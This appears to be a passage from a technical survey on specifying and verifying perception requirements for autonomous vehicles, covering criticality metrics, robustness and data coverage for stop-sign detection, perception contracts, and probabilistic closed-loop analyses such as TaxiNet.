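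A more basic limitation is that PKL measures how much the plan changes, not the harm that follows. Suppose the planner stops with a probability of 90% when its input includes an obstacle and 10% when it does not. If the detector misses a real obstacle, the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 = 1.76. If the detector reports an obstacle on an empty road, the two distributions swap and the result is again 1.76. The first error may kill somebody, while the second usually causes unnecessary braking.

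Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, treat the two errors separately and dispense with a planner. They calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid an object ahead:

a = (v − u)² / 2(R − (v − u)t)

where v is the speed of the car, u the speed of the object, R the distance between them and t a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. For an object that the detector missed, the metric is the highest a during the miss, with an extra term if the object speeds up or slows down. For a phantom, it is the average a multiplied by the time for which the phantom lasts, as a measure of the speed that the car loses for nothing.

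On the nuScenes dataset, AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars (false positives) than CenterPoint, 36,239 against 40,172. But its phantoms lasted longer and caused a greater total speed loss, 60,242 metres per second against 39,955, so the two metrics rank the systems differently. On a second dataset, Argoverse 2, CenterPoint's phantoms caused the greater speed loss. A third system, BEVFusion, had by far the lowest speed loss from phantoms on both datasets, but on nuScenes it also had the most critical misses of cars, 919 against AB3DMOT's 696.

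These totals can overstate the speed lost, because the average braking demand covers only the frames in which the car would have to brake, while the duration covers all of them. A phantom that lasts 20 seconds and requires braking of 1 metre per second squared for half a second therefore counts as a loss of 20 metres per second instead of 0.5. The largest value in the results is 200 metres per second, which is more speed than a road car could lose. The filter that selects relevant objects also ignores lanes, and Kaul and colleagues report that about 90% of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were outside the path of the car under test. They recommend the metrics for screening errors and finding failures, not for safety certification.

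| Metric | Result | What it assumes about the planner |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA with severity weights | Expected severity | It acts on the wrong output as the experts expected |
| Safety score of Volk and colleagues | A number from 0 to 1 | The published safe distances are enough for it |
| Planning-aware average precision | A number from 0 to 1 | It needs only the visible objects that affect its path |
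| PKL | A divergence | It resembles a network trained on human driving, and other road users do not react |
| Braking metrics of Kaul and colleagues | Metres per second squared, or metres per second | It brakes evenly in a straight line, 0.3 seconds after the object appears |

None of these sources derives its threshold from a tolerable hazard rate. Kaul and colleagues, for example, call a miss critical if the car must then brake at 4 metres per second squared or more, a value based on earlier braking scales. But a threshold in physical units is easy to convert into a distance. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 30 mph must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared if the vehicle is reported at 40 metres, and at 5.6 if it is reported at 20 metres. The required braking passes the critical value at about 26 metres, so the component must report the vehicle before that distance, just as it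 must report a stop sign by distance d. If the planner waits for five successive frames at 30 frames a second, reporting must start nearly 2 metres earlier.

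## Robustness, coverage and data requirements

A detection threshold applies only in the conditions in which developers test it, but a car also drives in rain, at dusk and past signs half hidden by branches. To extend the threshold, developers list the ways the input can vary (the dimensions of variation), set a range for each, and require the model to meet the threshold across those ranges. They then derive data requirements so that the training and test images include the same conditions. Hawkins's stop-sign example follows these steps, starting from MLR1, the mean average precision (mAP) threshold of 0.90.

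### Six features and their ranges

The robustness requirement, MLR2, states that the model shall reach the mAP of MLR1 over these features and ranges:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage | None, minor, severe |

Hawkins calls the list simplified and says developers can measure the effect of these features in simulations or laboratory tests. But the list gives numbers only for glare and obscuration, so two engineers could disagree on whether the fog in an image is medium or high, and on whether a model that fails only in fog denser than "high" violates MLR2. A sign that is 70% covered is outside the listed range, but the car still has to stop at it, so the vehicle team needs to know where the range ends.

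MLR2 also does not specify whether the model must reach 0.90 in every condition or only on average. Suppose 5% of the test images show high fog, and a detector finds no signs in those images but finds 95% of the signs in the others, with no false alarms. Its average precision over the whole test set is about 0.90, so it would pass if the requirement applies only on average.

### Data for every combination

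AMLAS requires developers to consider the relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness of the data. Hawkins writes five data requirements under these headings and checks each against the dataset.

| Property | Requirement | Check in the example | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The images represent those from the car's own camera | The camera differs, but has comparable performance and the same resolution | The camera's mounting position matters too |
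| Relevance | All signs in the images occur on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that the UK does not use | Removing German signs does not add the missing British ones |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained labellers and random checks | Labellers have to guess where a hidden edge lies |
| Balance | Every sign in the UK regulations has the same number of samples | The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and drops surplus speed signs | Merging is safe only if the car responds to all the merged signs in the same way |
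| Completeness | The samples represent each viable combination of the six features | Synthetic images make up for a shortage of heavy rain | Synthetic weather adds no new signs or roads |

Balancing the classes in a dataset is not enough if another feature is skewed. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data was 93.6% male, although doctors would use it for women as well. To show why accurate labels matter, they cite a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors once the specialists settled their disagreements about labels by discussion instead of a majority vote.

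The completeness requirement is the hardest to meet. The six features have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, before developers remove the impossible ones. The dataset contains about 52,000 images in 43 classes of signs, or about 30 images per combination if spread evenly. Hawkins sets aside 20% of each class for internal testing, which leaves about six test images per combination. Even if the six images are independent and the model classifies them all correctly, developers can be 95% confident only that its error rate for that combination is below about 39%.

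Those six images would also be spread over 43 classes. Hawkins describes completeness as having the features present in the samples for all classes. That makes 74,304 combinations of class and condition, which is more than the number of images. If the classes were balanced, there would be about 1,200 images of stop signs, too few for one in each of the 1,728 conditions. If half the conditions were impossible, the rest would have an average of 1.4 stop sign images each.

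Hawkins does not name the dataset, but its size and number of classes match a public benchmark that *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes. The benchmark has 51,840 images, 30 of each physical sign, so it covers 1,728 signs, which is coincidentally also the number of combinations. The 30 images of a sign come from a single drive past it, so they share the same weather and nearly the same light. If Hawkins used this benchmark, each combination would have on average one sign from one drive. The recordings date from daytime in March, October and November 2010, so night-time images would have to come from elsewhere.

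Stallkamp and colleagues keep all images of the same physical sign in one subset, because the training and test sets would otherwise not be independent. A team that sets aside 20% of each class for testing needs the same precaution, or it may test the model on images nearly identical to those used in training.

Software testers often require only pairwise coverage, in which every pair of levels of two features, such as high fog with severe damage, occurs at least once. The six features have 183 such pairs, and each image covers 15 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen conditions can cover them all. Pairwise coverage is enough only if no failure requires more than two features at once. For verification, Hawkins adds combinations that experts consider particularly difficult, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light, which involves three features.

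### What a haze level of 0.5 means on the road

To test the model in fog, Hawkins uses a method that Paterson, Wu and colleagues introduced in *DeepCert* (2021). It blends every pixel of an image with a uniform fog colour:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

Here x is the pixel's original colour, C the fog colour and ε the haze level, from 0 for a clear image to 1 for a blank one. For each image, a binary search narrows down the haze level at which the model's answer becomes wrong. The search tries only some levels, so it could miss a failure at a lower one. Formal verification can rule this out by checking all levels up to a limit. For 30 images and two small networks, Paterson and colleagues obtained the same values with both methods.

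Hawkins reports that the chosen model keeps the required mAP up to a haze level of 0.5. He does not relate this level to "low", "medium" or "high" fog, and Paterson and colleagues describe ε only as a proxy for density. But it is possible to convert it into visibility with the standard optical model, which Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, use to add fog to clear images. In uniform fog, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera from a distance ℓ is

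t = e^(−βℓ)

where β measures the thickness of the fog. The haze level of the object is then 1 − t. Visibility is the distance at which t has fallen to 5%, or 2.996/β, and fog by definition reduces visibility to less than a kilometre. At a haze level of 0.5, βℓ is ln 2, so visibility is about 4.3 times the distance to the sign. For a sign 80 metres away, that means 346 metres.

A haze level therefore does not correspond to a single fog density. The next table gives the level for signs at different distances, calculated from the same formulas.

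| Visibility | Haze of a sign at 80 m | At 40 m | At 20 m | Distance at which haze reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 231 m |
| 600 m | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 139 m |
| 300 m | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 69 m |
| 150 m | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 35 m |
| 50 m | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 12 m |

According to *SynFog* (2024), a Chinese national standard classes visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres as heavy, thick and dense fog. When visibility is 150 metres, the test result supports detection only within 35 metres of the sign, but requirement SR1 covers the last 80 metres. A car travelling at about 29 mph can stop within 35 metres if it starts braking after half a second and slows at 3 metres per second squared. The vehicle team could use 29 mph as a speed limit for dense fog if the car can measure visibility.

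The conversion assumes that the test images resemble photos taken in real fog. A uniform veil is realistic for a picture cropped to the sign, because everything in it is about equally far from the camera. In a full road scene, the background should fade more than the sign. Hawkins calls the selected model "Model 3b", and Paterson and colleagues also have a model 3B, which classifies 32 × 32 pixel images into seven speed limits. If they are the same model, the result is about classifying speed signs, not detecting stop signs.

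A haze test can also overstate a model's robustness. In the experiments by Paterson and colleagues, haze hardly reduced accuracy on one class of speed signs, because both of the larger models assigned a blank image to that class. The most accurate model in clear weather is also not always the most accurate in fog. Model 3A was more accurate than model 3B on clear images (98.8% against 98.4%), but less accurate at haze levels above about 0.7.

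Hawkins also uses simple mathematical models to add fog to the dataset. If the training and test images contain the same artificial fog, a good result may mean only that the model has learned to handle that kind of fog. Sakaridis and colleagues also trained on synthetic fog, but evaluated their models on 101 real images of foggy driving scenes. Performance on these real images improved significantly, which shows that synthetic fog can be useful in training.

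### Human ability as the reference

Hawkins says the fog test should show that the component spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. MLR2 contains no such comparison, and the example includes no test of human drivers. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to turn this idea into a requirement. Under that requirement, a change to an image that does not affect people's decisions should not affect the model's.

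The visual change in an image is 1 minus an existing estimate of how much visual information survives, where an estimate of 1 means that the image is as good as the original. The visual change is set to 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image. This makes different disturbances comparable, since brightening may help in a dark picture but may hide the object in a bright one.

Hu and colleagues asked about 2,000 people to decide whether images, each shown for 200 milliseconds, contained a car. For each of eight disturbances, including blur, frost and changes in brightness but not fog, they prepared 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and collected five answers per image. They then looked for the amount of visual change at which people's performance dropped significantly. With frost, accuracy held up to a visual change of 0.84.

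Within the range of image changes that people tolerate, the model must meet two kinds of requirement. It must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals, and its answers before and after a change must agree as consistently as they do for minimal changes. Developers can check the second requirement on unlabelled images, because it only compares the model's answers with each other.

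None of the 13 image classifiers in the study met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the gaps were often small. ResNet-50's accuracy, for example, fell from 99.53% to 99.08% with added noise. The statistical test is strict because it adds a margin for sampling error to the measured accuracy loss and requires the total to be zero or less. A model that lost no accuracy would therefore fail. With its reported sampling error, ResNet-50 would have failed even with a perfect score on the noisy images. A usable safety requirement has to state how much accuracy loss is tolerable, based on the hazard analysis.

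The accuracy requirement is relative, so it cannot replace a performance threshold. A model that recognises one in three original images and one in three altered ones satisfies it, as Hu and colleagues illustrate. The human limits also depend on the images. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on one dataset but 0.61 on another with much lower resolution. A team working on stop signs in fog would therefore have to run its own experiment, but 5,000 answers at 200 milliseconds of viewing each require only about 17 minutes of viewing time.

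Matching human ability may also not be enough. A driver who can barely see slows down, but an automated car with equally poor perception may not. The experiment may also underestimate what people can recognise on the road, because a driver approaching a junction has more than 200 milliseconds to look for a sign.

### Thresholds tied to parts of the ODD

AMLAS separates the performance threshold from the conditions in which it applies, as in MLR1 and MLR2. Shahbeigi and colleagues combine the two in their lane-keeping case study by dividing the ODD into partial operational domains (PODs), such as driving in sunshine, and setting performance requirements for each. Developers start with one POD and create the next by changing an attribute that affects the model, for instance from sun to rain. They continue until the PODs together cover every part of the ODD that is relevant to the model.

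Thresholds can differ between PODs. For example, the model might have to detect stop signs from 80 metres in clear weather but only from 35 metres in dense fog, where the car drives more slowly. If the model fails in one POD, the developers also know which conditions to report to the vehicle team. But the fog requirement keeps the car safe only if the car recognises the fog and slows down, so each boundary between PODs can introduce a new domain assumption.

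A set of PODs can also appear more complete than it is. In the case study's example, merging a sunny POD with a rainy one gives a tree that contains both sun and rain. The tree alone does not show whether anyone has tested low sun during a shower, when the wet road reflects the light. The case study leaves the specification of PODs to future work.

Developers keep the number of PODs manageable by leaving out attributes that do not affect the model, and they tag the omitted attributes in the ODD so that others can review the decision. The case study gives ambient temperature as an attribute that may be irrelevant to lane detection. But a related paper, *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025), lists extreme temperature among the factors that can degrade a camera. It proposes a more systematic way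 to choose the conditions.

### Situation coverage

Situation coverage measures which situations in a system's surroundings the tests have included, whereas code coverage measures which parts of the program they have run. Engineers choose the relevant factors, divide each into a few states and arrange the combinations in a grid. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues use such grids to write requirements rather than to generate tests.

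They start from an existing list of 30 factors that degrade car cameras. Experts would select those that matter to the model, define states such as "normal", "low" and "high", and note which factors occur together. Each row of the resulting grid then becomes a POD to which a performance requirement can refer. The published grids contain 22 factors in five groups:

| Group | Example | Rows in the grid |
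|---|---|---|
| Differences between cameras | Misaligned lens | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics | 36 |
| Usage | Scratched lens | 108 |
| Environment | Low illumination | 12 |
| Interaction with the vehicle | Distortion by the windscreen | 24 |

The work is a position paper and uses expert input only as an illustration. It tests no model, so it provides no evidence that requirements written this way prevent more failures. The five grids have 252 rows in total, but each covers only one group, so a scratched lens and low illumination never appear in the same row. Combining all the groups would give about 80.6 million rows, and the paper leaves choosing the most critical ones to future work.

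Ruling out impossible combinations does little to reduce the number of rows. It removes none in four of the five groups, and in the usage group it cuts the number only from 144 to 108. The published extract for that group still has a row with a lens scratch but no obstruction, although the paper lists the two as occurring together.

The selection rule also excludes factors that affect only the frame rate or cause dropped frames, because they do not change the content of an image. But for a tracker, a run of dropped frames is as bad as a run of missed signs. Another requirement has to limit runs of dropped frames, and the people who write it may not know that the ML team has excluded them.

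### Conditions that nobody listed

Every coverage figure depends on the list of features used to calculate it. A water droplet on the lens could blur the stop sign, but the six features of MLR2 include neither blur nor water on the lens, so the model has no requirement to handle it. The data requirement refers to the same six features, so nobody has to collect such images, and the verification tests add images at the extremes of the same ranges. The team could have data for all 1,728 combinations and still not know how the model performs with a droplet on the lens.

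Checklists can help a team notice such a gap. CV-HAZOP, which applies the guide words of HAZOP to computer vision, has 1,470 entries on what can go wrong between the light source and the algorithm. Hu and colleagues judged 954 of them relevant to changes in single images, but used the checklist to filter existing image transformations rather than to discover new conditions. Of 50 transformations in two software libraries, 45 matched the checklist, 31 could vary continuously, and 8 remained after they kept one per entry. Most of the 954 entries therefore led to no requirement, and a condition that no library can simulate would not have appeared.

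Lists compiled by experts also have gaps. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues note that their list of camera factors omits unusual cases, such as reflections that create ghost images of objects.

A team can also look for unlisted conditions by studying the model's failures. Paterson and colleagues suggest examining images that the model gets wrong after only a slight disturbance, in case they share a feature that nobody had considered. In the POD method, developers who discover a new relevant attribute must update both the PODs and the requirements. But a failure can reveal a condition only if at least one image contains it. None of these works measures how many unlisted conditions its method finds, so they provide no basis for claiming that a list is nearly complete.

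Driving data can give a rough estimate of how often a vehicle will meet a new condition. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 10,000 recorded approaches to stop signs include 20 conditions that each occur once, the chance that the next approach brings a new condition is about 20 in 10,000. With a budget of 2 failures in 10,000 approaches, as for the aircraft braking alert, the model would have to cope with at least nine out of ten of these new conditions, even if it never failed in any other. The estimate includes only conditions that reviewers can recognise in the recordings, so it would miss a lens misalignment too slight for anyone to notice.

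## Deriving perception requirements from what the planner needs

Robustness and coverage requirements extend a threshold to more conditions, but the threshold still depends on what someone believed the planner needs. Engineers can instead take the planner and the controller (the part that turns a plan into steering and braking) as given, compute which perception errors the vehicle can tolerate, and make the result the perception requirement. In terms of the satisfaction argument, they calculate the specification from the system-level requirement and the domain assumptions, rather than proposing a specification and then checking it.

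### Contracts between components

Engineers can specify a component with an assume-guarantee contract, a pair (a, g) of an assumption and a guarantee. The component satisfies the contract if g holds whenever a does. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Graebener, Incer and Murray, 2025) distinguishes three outcomes. The contract is active if a and g both hold, fails if a holds but g does not, and is idle if a is false.

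Suppose a stop-sign detector's contract assumes visibility of at least 150 metres and guarantees that the detector will report a sign at least 60 metres before the stop line. If fog reduces visibility below 150 metres, the guarantee no longer applies. The car may then drive past the sign without the detector violating its contract, so another component's contract or the ODD has to cover the fog.

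Engineers can combine contracts. If the planner assumes a report at least 50 metres before the line and guarantees that the car stops, the detector's guarantee implies the planner's assumption. The combined contract guarantees that the car stops whenever visibility is at least 150 metres, and it no longer includes the reporting distance. Graebener and colleagues calculate such combinations with a software tool called Pacti. If the planner needs five successive reports and the detector guarantees only one, engineers can find the mismatch by comparing the contracts, but only if the planning team has written into the planner's contract that it waits for five reports.

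### Perception contracts

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign adapted the idea to learned perception. A perception contract is a function M that assigns to every true state x of the vehicle a set M(x) of permitted perception outputs. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state x and every environment e within a stated range, the real output h(x, e) lies in M(x).
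- **Correctness:** if the vehicle is in a safe set R and the controller receives any value from M(x), the vehicle is still in R at the next step.

Safety then follows by induction, because the vehicle starts in R and each value perception produces is in M(x), which keeps the next state in R. M(x) has to be large enough to contain the values perception really produces, including its errors, but small enough that none of them leads the vehicle out of R.

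A small invented example shows how to compute the permitted errors. A car must stay within 2.0 metres of the lane centre. Ten times a second, perception reports the car's offset ŷ from the centre. The controller shifts the car back by a tenth of the reported offset, but never by more than 10 centimetres:

y′ = y − s, where s = 0.1ŷ, limited to between −0.1 and 0.1 metres

Here y is the true offset and y′ is the offset one step later. As long as y is at most 1.9 metres, no single output can push the car over the limit, however wrong it is. At 2.0 metres, perception must place the car on the correct side of the lane centre, which allows an error of up to 2.0 metres. An error bound of 2.0 metres is therefore sufficient everywhere. It is also the largest constant bound that keeps the car within the limit, because the car gradually moves to wherever perception reports an offset of zero, so a permanent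 error of 2.1 metres would take it past the limit.

The answer changes if R is tightened to require that the car's deviation never grows, a property control engineers often use to prove stability. The reported offset must then always have the correct sign, so the tolerable error is only as large as the offset itself.

| True offset | Tolerable error if the car must stay within 2.0 m | Tolerable error if the offset must never grow |
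|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | Any | 0.1 m |
| 1.2 m | Any | 1.2 m |
| 1.95 m | 2.45 m | 1.95 m |
| 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |

The second requirement is strictest near the lane centre, where the car is safest and precision matters least. A team that adopted it without doing this calculation might spend months improving the detector's precision there.

These figures also rely on the car being able to move sideways without turning. A real car travelling at 15 metres per second and pointing 3 degrees away from the lane direction drifts outward at 0.79 metres per second. From an offset of 1.9 metres, it would cross the limit in about 0.13 seconds, so a single wrong output could matter there after all.

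### How often real perception conforms

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) used a model that includes the car's heading, with the same limit of 2.0 metres. A network called LaneNet located the lane in simulated camera images from three types of road in two lighting conditions. The researchers divided offsets of up to 1.2 metres and headings of up to 15 degrees into a grid, then used linear regression to find the typical output for each cell, including any systematic bias. An optimisation program found the output nearest to the typical one that would make the controller violate the safety condition, and the distance between the two became the permitted radius. The researchers also checked the result against the controller's program code.

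In several of the finest grid's 160 cells, more than 90% of the outputs fell within the permitted radius, but very few did near the lane centre. This happened because the safety condition required that a measure of the car's deviation never grow. When that measure was the offset alone, the band of low conformance ran along the lane centre, as expected from the invented example. Hsieh and colleagues observed the same pattern with a field robot that drives between rows of corn. They warn against reading the conformance rate as a probability of safety, because the test images may not occur in the same proportions as on the road.

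In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) start from the data instead. They sample states and environments, fit a set that contains a chosen share of the perception outputs, and compute every state the vehicle could reach if perception returned any value in that set. If some of these states are unsafe, the algorithm removes the environments with the largest errors, divides the starting positions into smaller groups and tries again. It returns either a contract and the environments in which that contract is enough for safety, or a counterexample.

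They applied this to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera from 2.3 kilometres away, and to a drone that flies through a series of gates.

| | Aircraft landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| Target for conformance | 90% | 70% |
| Conformance on sampled data | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance along simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe flights in the accepted environments | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
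| Unsafe flights in the rejected environments | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The last row suggests that the algorithm rejected mostly the right environments. An engineer might not have guessed its boundary for the aircraft. A low sun made the runway too bright for the network even when the general light level was close to ideal, but it helped in dim light. An ODD with separate limits for brightness and sun angle could not express this interaction.

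However, the safety proof requires every output to conform. In the 30 landings, about 410 of 30,000 outputs violated the contract, an average of 14 per landing. The aircraft still landed safely each time, although one flight left the region predicted in the proof. Presumably most violations were small or brief enough for the controller to recover. The contract doesn't limit consecutive violations, so this tolerance was observed but not proved. Thirty safe landings show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 10 landings would fail. By comparison, the aircraft braking alert, which was only a backup for the pilots, had a limit of 2 in 10,000.

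Li and colleagues also point out that the guarantee holds only while the input distribution stays the same as when they built the contract.

### Using the contract while driving

A contract describes which outputs can occur in a known state, but the software in a moving car has only the output. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) therefore uses a second network to estimate, for each output, the set of true states that could have produced it. The software picks the riskiest of these states and passes the corresponding observation to the controller. If perception reports a car 30 metres ahead and the true distance could be anywhere between 20 and 35 metres, the controller acts as if it were 20.

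The designers can then accept an inaccurate estimate from perception as long as the true state lies in the set, although a very large set would make the car drive too cautiously.

Miao and colleagues tested the idea in simulation on a car that keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. They combined three tracks, six weather conditions and three controllers into 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with real perception. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and the corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average. The researchers used YOLOv8n, a small model from 2023, to detect vehicles and chose extreme weather, so the 45 failures do not indicate how often current systems fail.

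Counting their results by controller gives a pattern that they do not discuss:

| Steering method | Safe in bad weather without correction | Safe in bad weather with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit, modified | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Stanley, modified | 0 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Simple geometric steering | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

The networks, tracks and weather were the same in each row, so whether the corrected perception was good enough depended on the controller. This supports deriving the requirement from the controller. Miao and colleagues attribute all 12 remaining failures to the true state lying outside the estimated set. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

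Their safety theorem also requires any control action that is safe in the riskiest state to be safe in every less risky state. This is plausible for the distance to the vehicle ahead, because braking for a closer vehicle also avoids one further away, but it can fail for lane position. If the car might be 2.0 metres right of centre or 1.95 metres left, steering left is correct in the first, riskier case but takes the car out of its lane in the second. When the uncertainty spans both sides of the lane, the planner cannot safely treat any single state as the worst case.

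### The weakest assumption for a taxiing aircraft

A perception contract starts with a particular network. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, instead derive requirements that any network would have to meet. Their case study is TaxiNet, a network that uses camera images to estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline of a taxiway. It is part of an experimental Boeing system that keeps the aircraft on the centreline. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

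The researchers describe the controller and the aircraft's movement as a finite set of states with transitions between them. In the simplest version, the taxiway has three strips (left, centre and right) and the aircraft has three headings (left, roughly straight and right), so the network can give nine different estimates. The analysis then proceeds as follows:

1. Check that the aircraft is safe if every estimate is correct. This finds mistakes in the controller itself.
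2. Allow every estimate to be wrong in any way, and find the transitions that lead to an unsafe state.
3. Work backwards to the estimates that make these transitions unavoidable, and forbid those estimates.

The remaining rules are the weakest assumption. At least in the model, they are the least demanding requirement on the perception component that still keeps the aircraft safe, and any component that breaks them can lead to a violation.

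| True state of the aircraft | Safe commands | Harmless estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Centre strip, roughly straight | All | 9 of 9 |
| Right strip, roughly straight | Straight on or left | 6 of 9 |
| Right strip, heading right | Left only | 3 of 9 |

In the second row, the estimate "left strip, heading right" gets both values wrong but is harmless, because the controller responds by going straight. In the third row, the estimate "right strip, heading left" gets only the heading wrong, but the controller again goes straight and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. An accuracy score would penalize the harmless error more than the dangerous one.

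Developers can check such rules on single labelled images. They can also use the rules in training, by counting every harmless estimate as correct, though Păsăreanu and colleagues leave that for future work. Boeing uses the rules to help elicit requirements for the network.

A second version of the assumption refers only to the sequence of estimates, since the true position is unknown during operation. It can run as a monitor that detects when the estimates no longer guarantee safety. The researchers confirmed that the model with this monitor never reaches an unsafe state. But they found that, for both versions of the network they tried, the probability that the assumption is violated approaches 1 as the aircraft taxis for longer. The monitor is therefore useful only if the aircraft has a safe response, such as stopping, and alarms are rare enough for an airport to tolerate.

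### From error rates to a probability of failure

TaxiNet's estimates are not always harmless, so engineers also need to know how often the aircraft would leave the taxiway. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculate this from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the network gives each answer for each true state. For example, the aircraft was heading roughly straight in 7,035 of 11,108 images, and the network classified 4,748 of those 7,035 correctly (67.5%).

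The analysis replaces the camera and the network with a random draw from these frequencies. This draw, the controller and the aircraft's movement together form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. A standard program then computes the probability that the aircraft reaches an unsafe state within a given number of steps.

The published matrices show how far a network's accuracy can differ from its effect on the aircraft. Suppose the aircraft is in the outermost of five strips on the right and heading right, so that only a left turn is safe. If the network's strip and heading outputs are independent, as the researchers assume, it gets both right in about 18% of images. Yet about 80% of its estimates make the controller turn left. The requirement for this state should therefore apply to how often the controller turns left, and the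 errors to reduce are the 20% of estimates that don't produce a left turn.

A run-time guard helps by rejecting images when the network's internal activity matches patterns that the researchers associate with large errors. The system then takes another image. About 82% of images pass. With the guard, the share of estimates that lead to a left turn in the same corner of the taxiway rises to about 88%.

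An error with a zero count in the confusion matrix may still occur. In 629 images from the outermost right strip, the network never placed the aircraft on the left. This shows, with 95% confidence, only that it does so in less than about 0.5% of such images. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the result, but ignored transitions that did not occur in their data. The intervals therefore do not account for rare, gross errors, which may be the most dangerous kind.

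Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, apply the same idea to a car approaching a pavement where there may be a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop just before the pavement if there is a pedestrian, and must not stop otherwise. They write these requirements as logical formulas and calculate the probability that the car satisfies them. They argue that maximising recall is not always the best way to satisfy the requirements, because detectors with higher recall tend to produce more false alarms, which make the car stop when it must not.

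This is true of the combined requirement, but it can mislead, as an example with two hypothetical detectors shows. The car has to recognise a pedestrian in three successive steps to stop in time, and a false alarm in the last step makes it stop unnecessarily. Pedestrians are present on 1 approach in 100.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall per step | 99% | 95% |
| False alarms per step | 10% | 2% |
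| Approaches that violate any requirement | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Failures to stop when a pedestrian is present | 3.0% | 14.3% |

Detector B satisfies the combined requirement more often but fails to stop for pedestrians nearly five times as often. Engineers should therefore compute a separate probability for each formula and compare it with the tolerable rate for that hazard.

In both studies, the Markov chain draws each error independently of the previous one. This assumption made the system look safer than it was in the case of the aircraft braking alert, but it can have the opposite effect here. If a detector has a recall of 95% and its errors are independent, a car that needs three correct detections in a row succeeds 86% of the time. If the detector instead always detects 95% of pedestrians and never detects the rest, the car succeeds 95% of the time. Which assumption is cautious depends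 on whether the planner needs a correct detection in every image or only in some of them.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly accounts for persistent errors. It divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones, builds a separate table for each, and analyses 20 steps in each condition as well as transitions between the two conditions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of estimates are dangerous in bright light and 35% in the dark, and that half the journeys are dark. A single table would use the average, 20%, and give a 0.8% probability of three dangerous estimates in a row. Separate tables give 2.2%. They still do not capture causes that persist within one lighting condition, such as a dirty lens.

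### Injecting errors in simulation

When a planner is too complicated for a formal model, engineers can run its software in a simulator with perfect perception data, then introduce errors and increase them until the vehicle becomes unsafe. Philipp and colleagues (2021) did this in *Simulation-Based Elicitation of Accuracy Requirements for the Environmental Perception of Autonomous Vehicles*. They used a prototype planner from test drives in Hamburg and an urban scenario with an oncoming vehicle. They varied the errors in the data about that vehicle to find the boundary between errors the planner could tolerate and errors that made it unsafe. The resulting quantitative requirements on perception are specific to that planner in that scenario.

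In the lane-keeping example, such a search can find the longest time a constant error in the reported offset can last before the car moves more than 2.0 metres from the lane centre. The next table gives these times for errors that push the car outward.

| Size of the error | Car starts at the lane centre | Car starts 1.2 m from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m or less | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| 2.5 m | 21 steps (2.1 s) | 9 steps (0.9 s) |
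| 3.0 m or more | 20 steps (2.0 s) | 8 steps (0.8 s) |

A fixed bound of 2.0 metres on every output would be stricter than necessary, because the car can tolerate brief errors of any size. If the car normally stays within 1.2 metres of the centre, the requirement could allow errors of more than 2.0 metres for up to 8 consecutive images. A limit on consecutive large errors is also easier to relate to real detectors, which sometimes briefly lose a lane marking completely.

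As well as limiting the length of each run of wrong images, a complete requirement must state how long perception has to work correctly between runs. After 8 wrong images, the car may be 2.0 metres from the centre, and it needs 8 correct ones to return to 1.2 metres. If a second run begins sooner, the car can leave its lane even though neither run exceeds the limit. An injection study that tests only one error per simulation would not reveal this failure.

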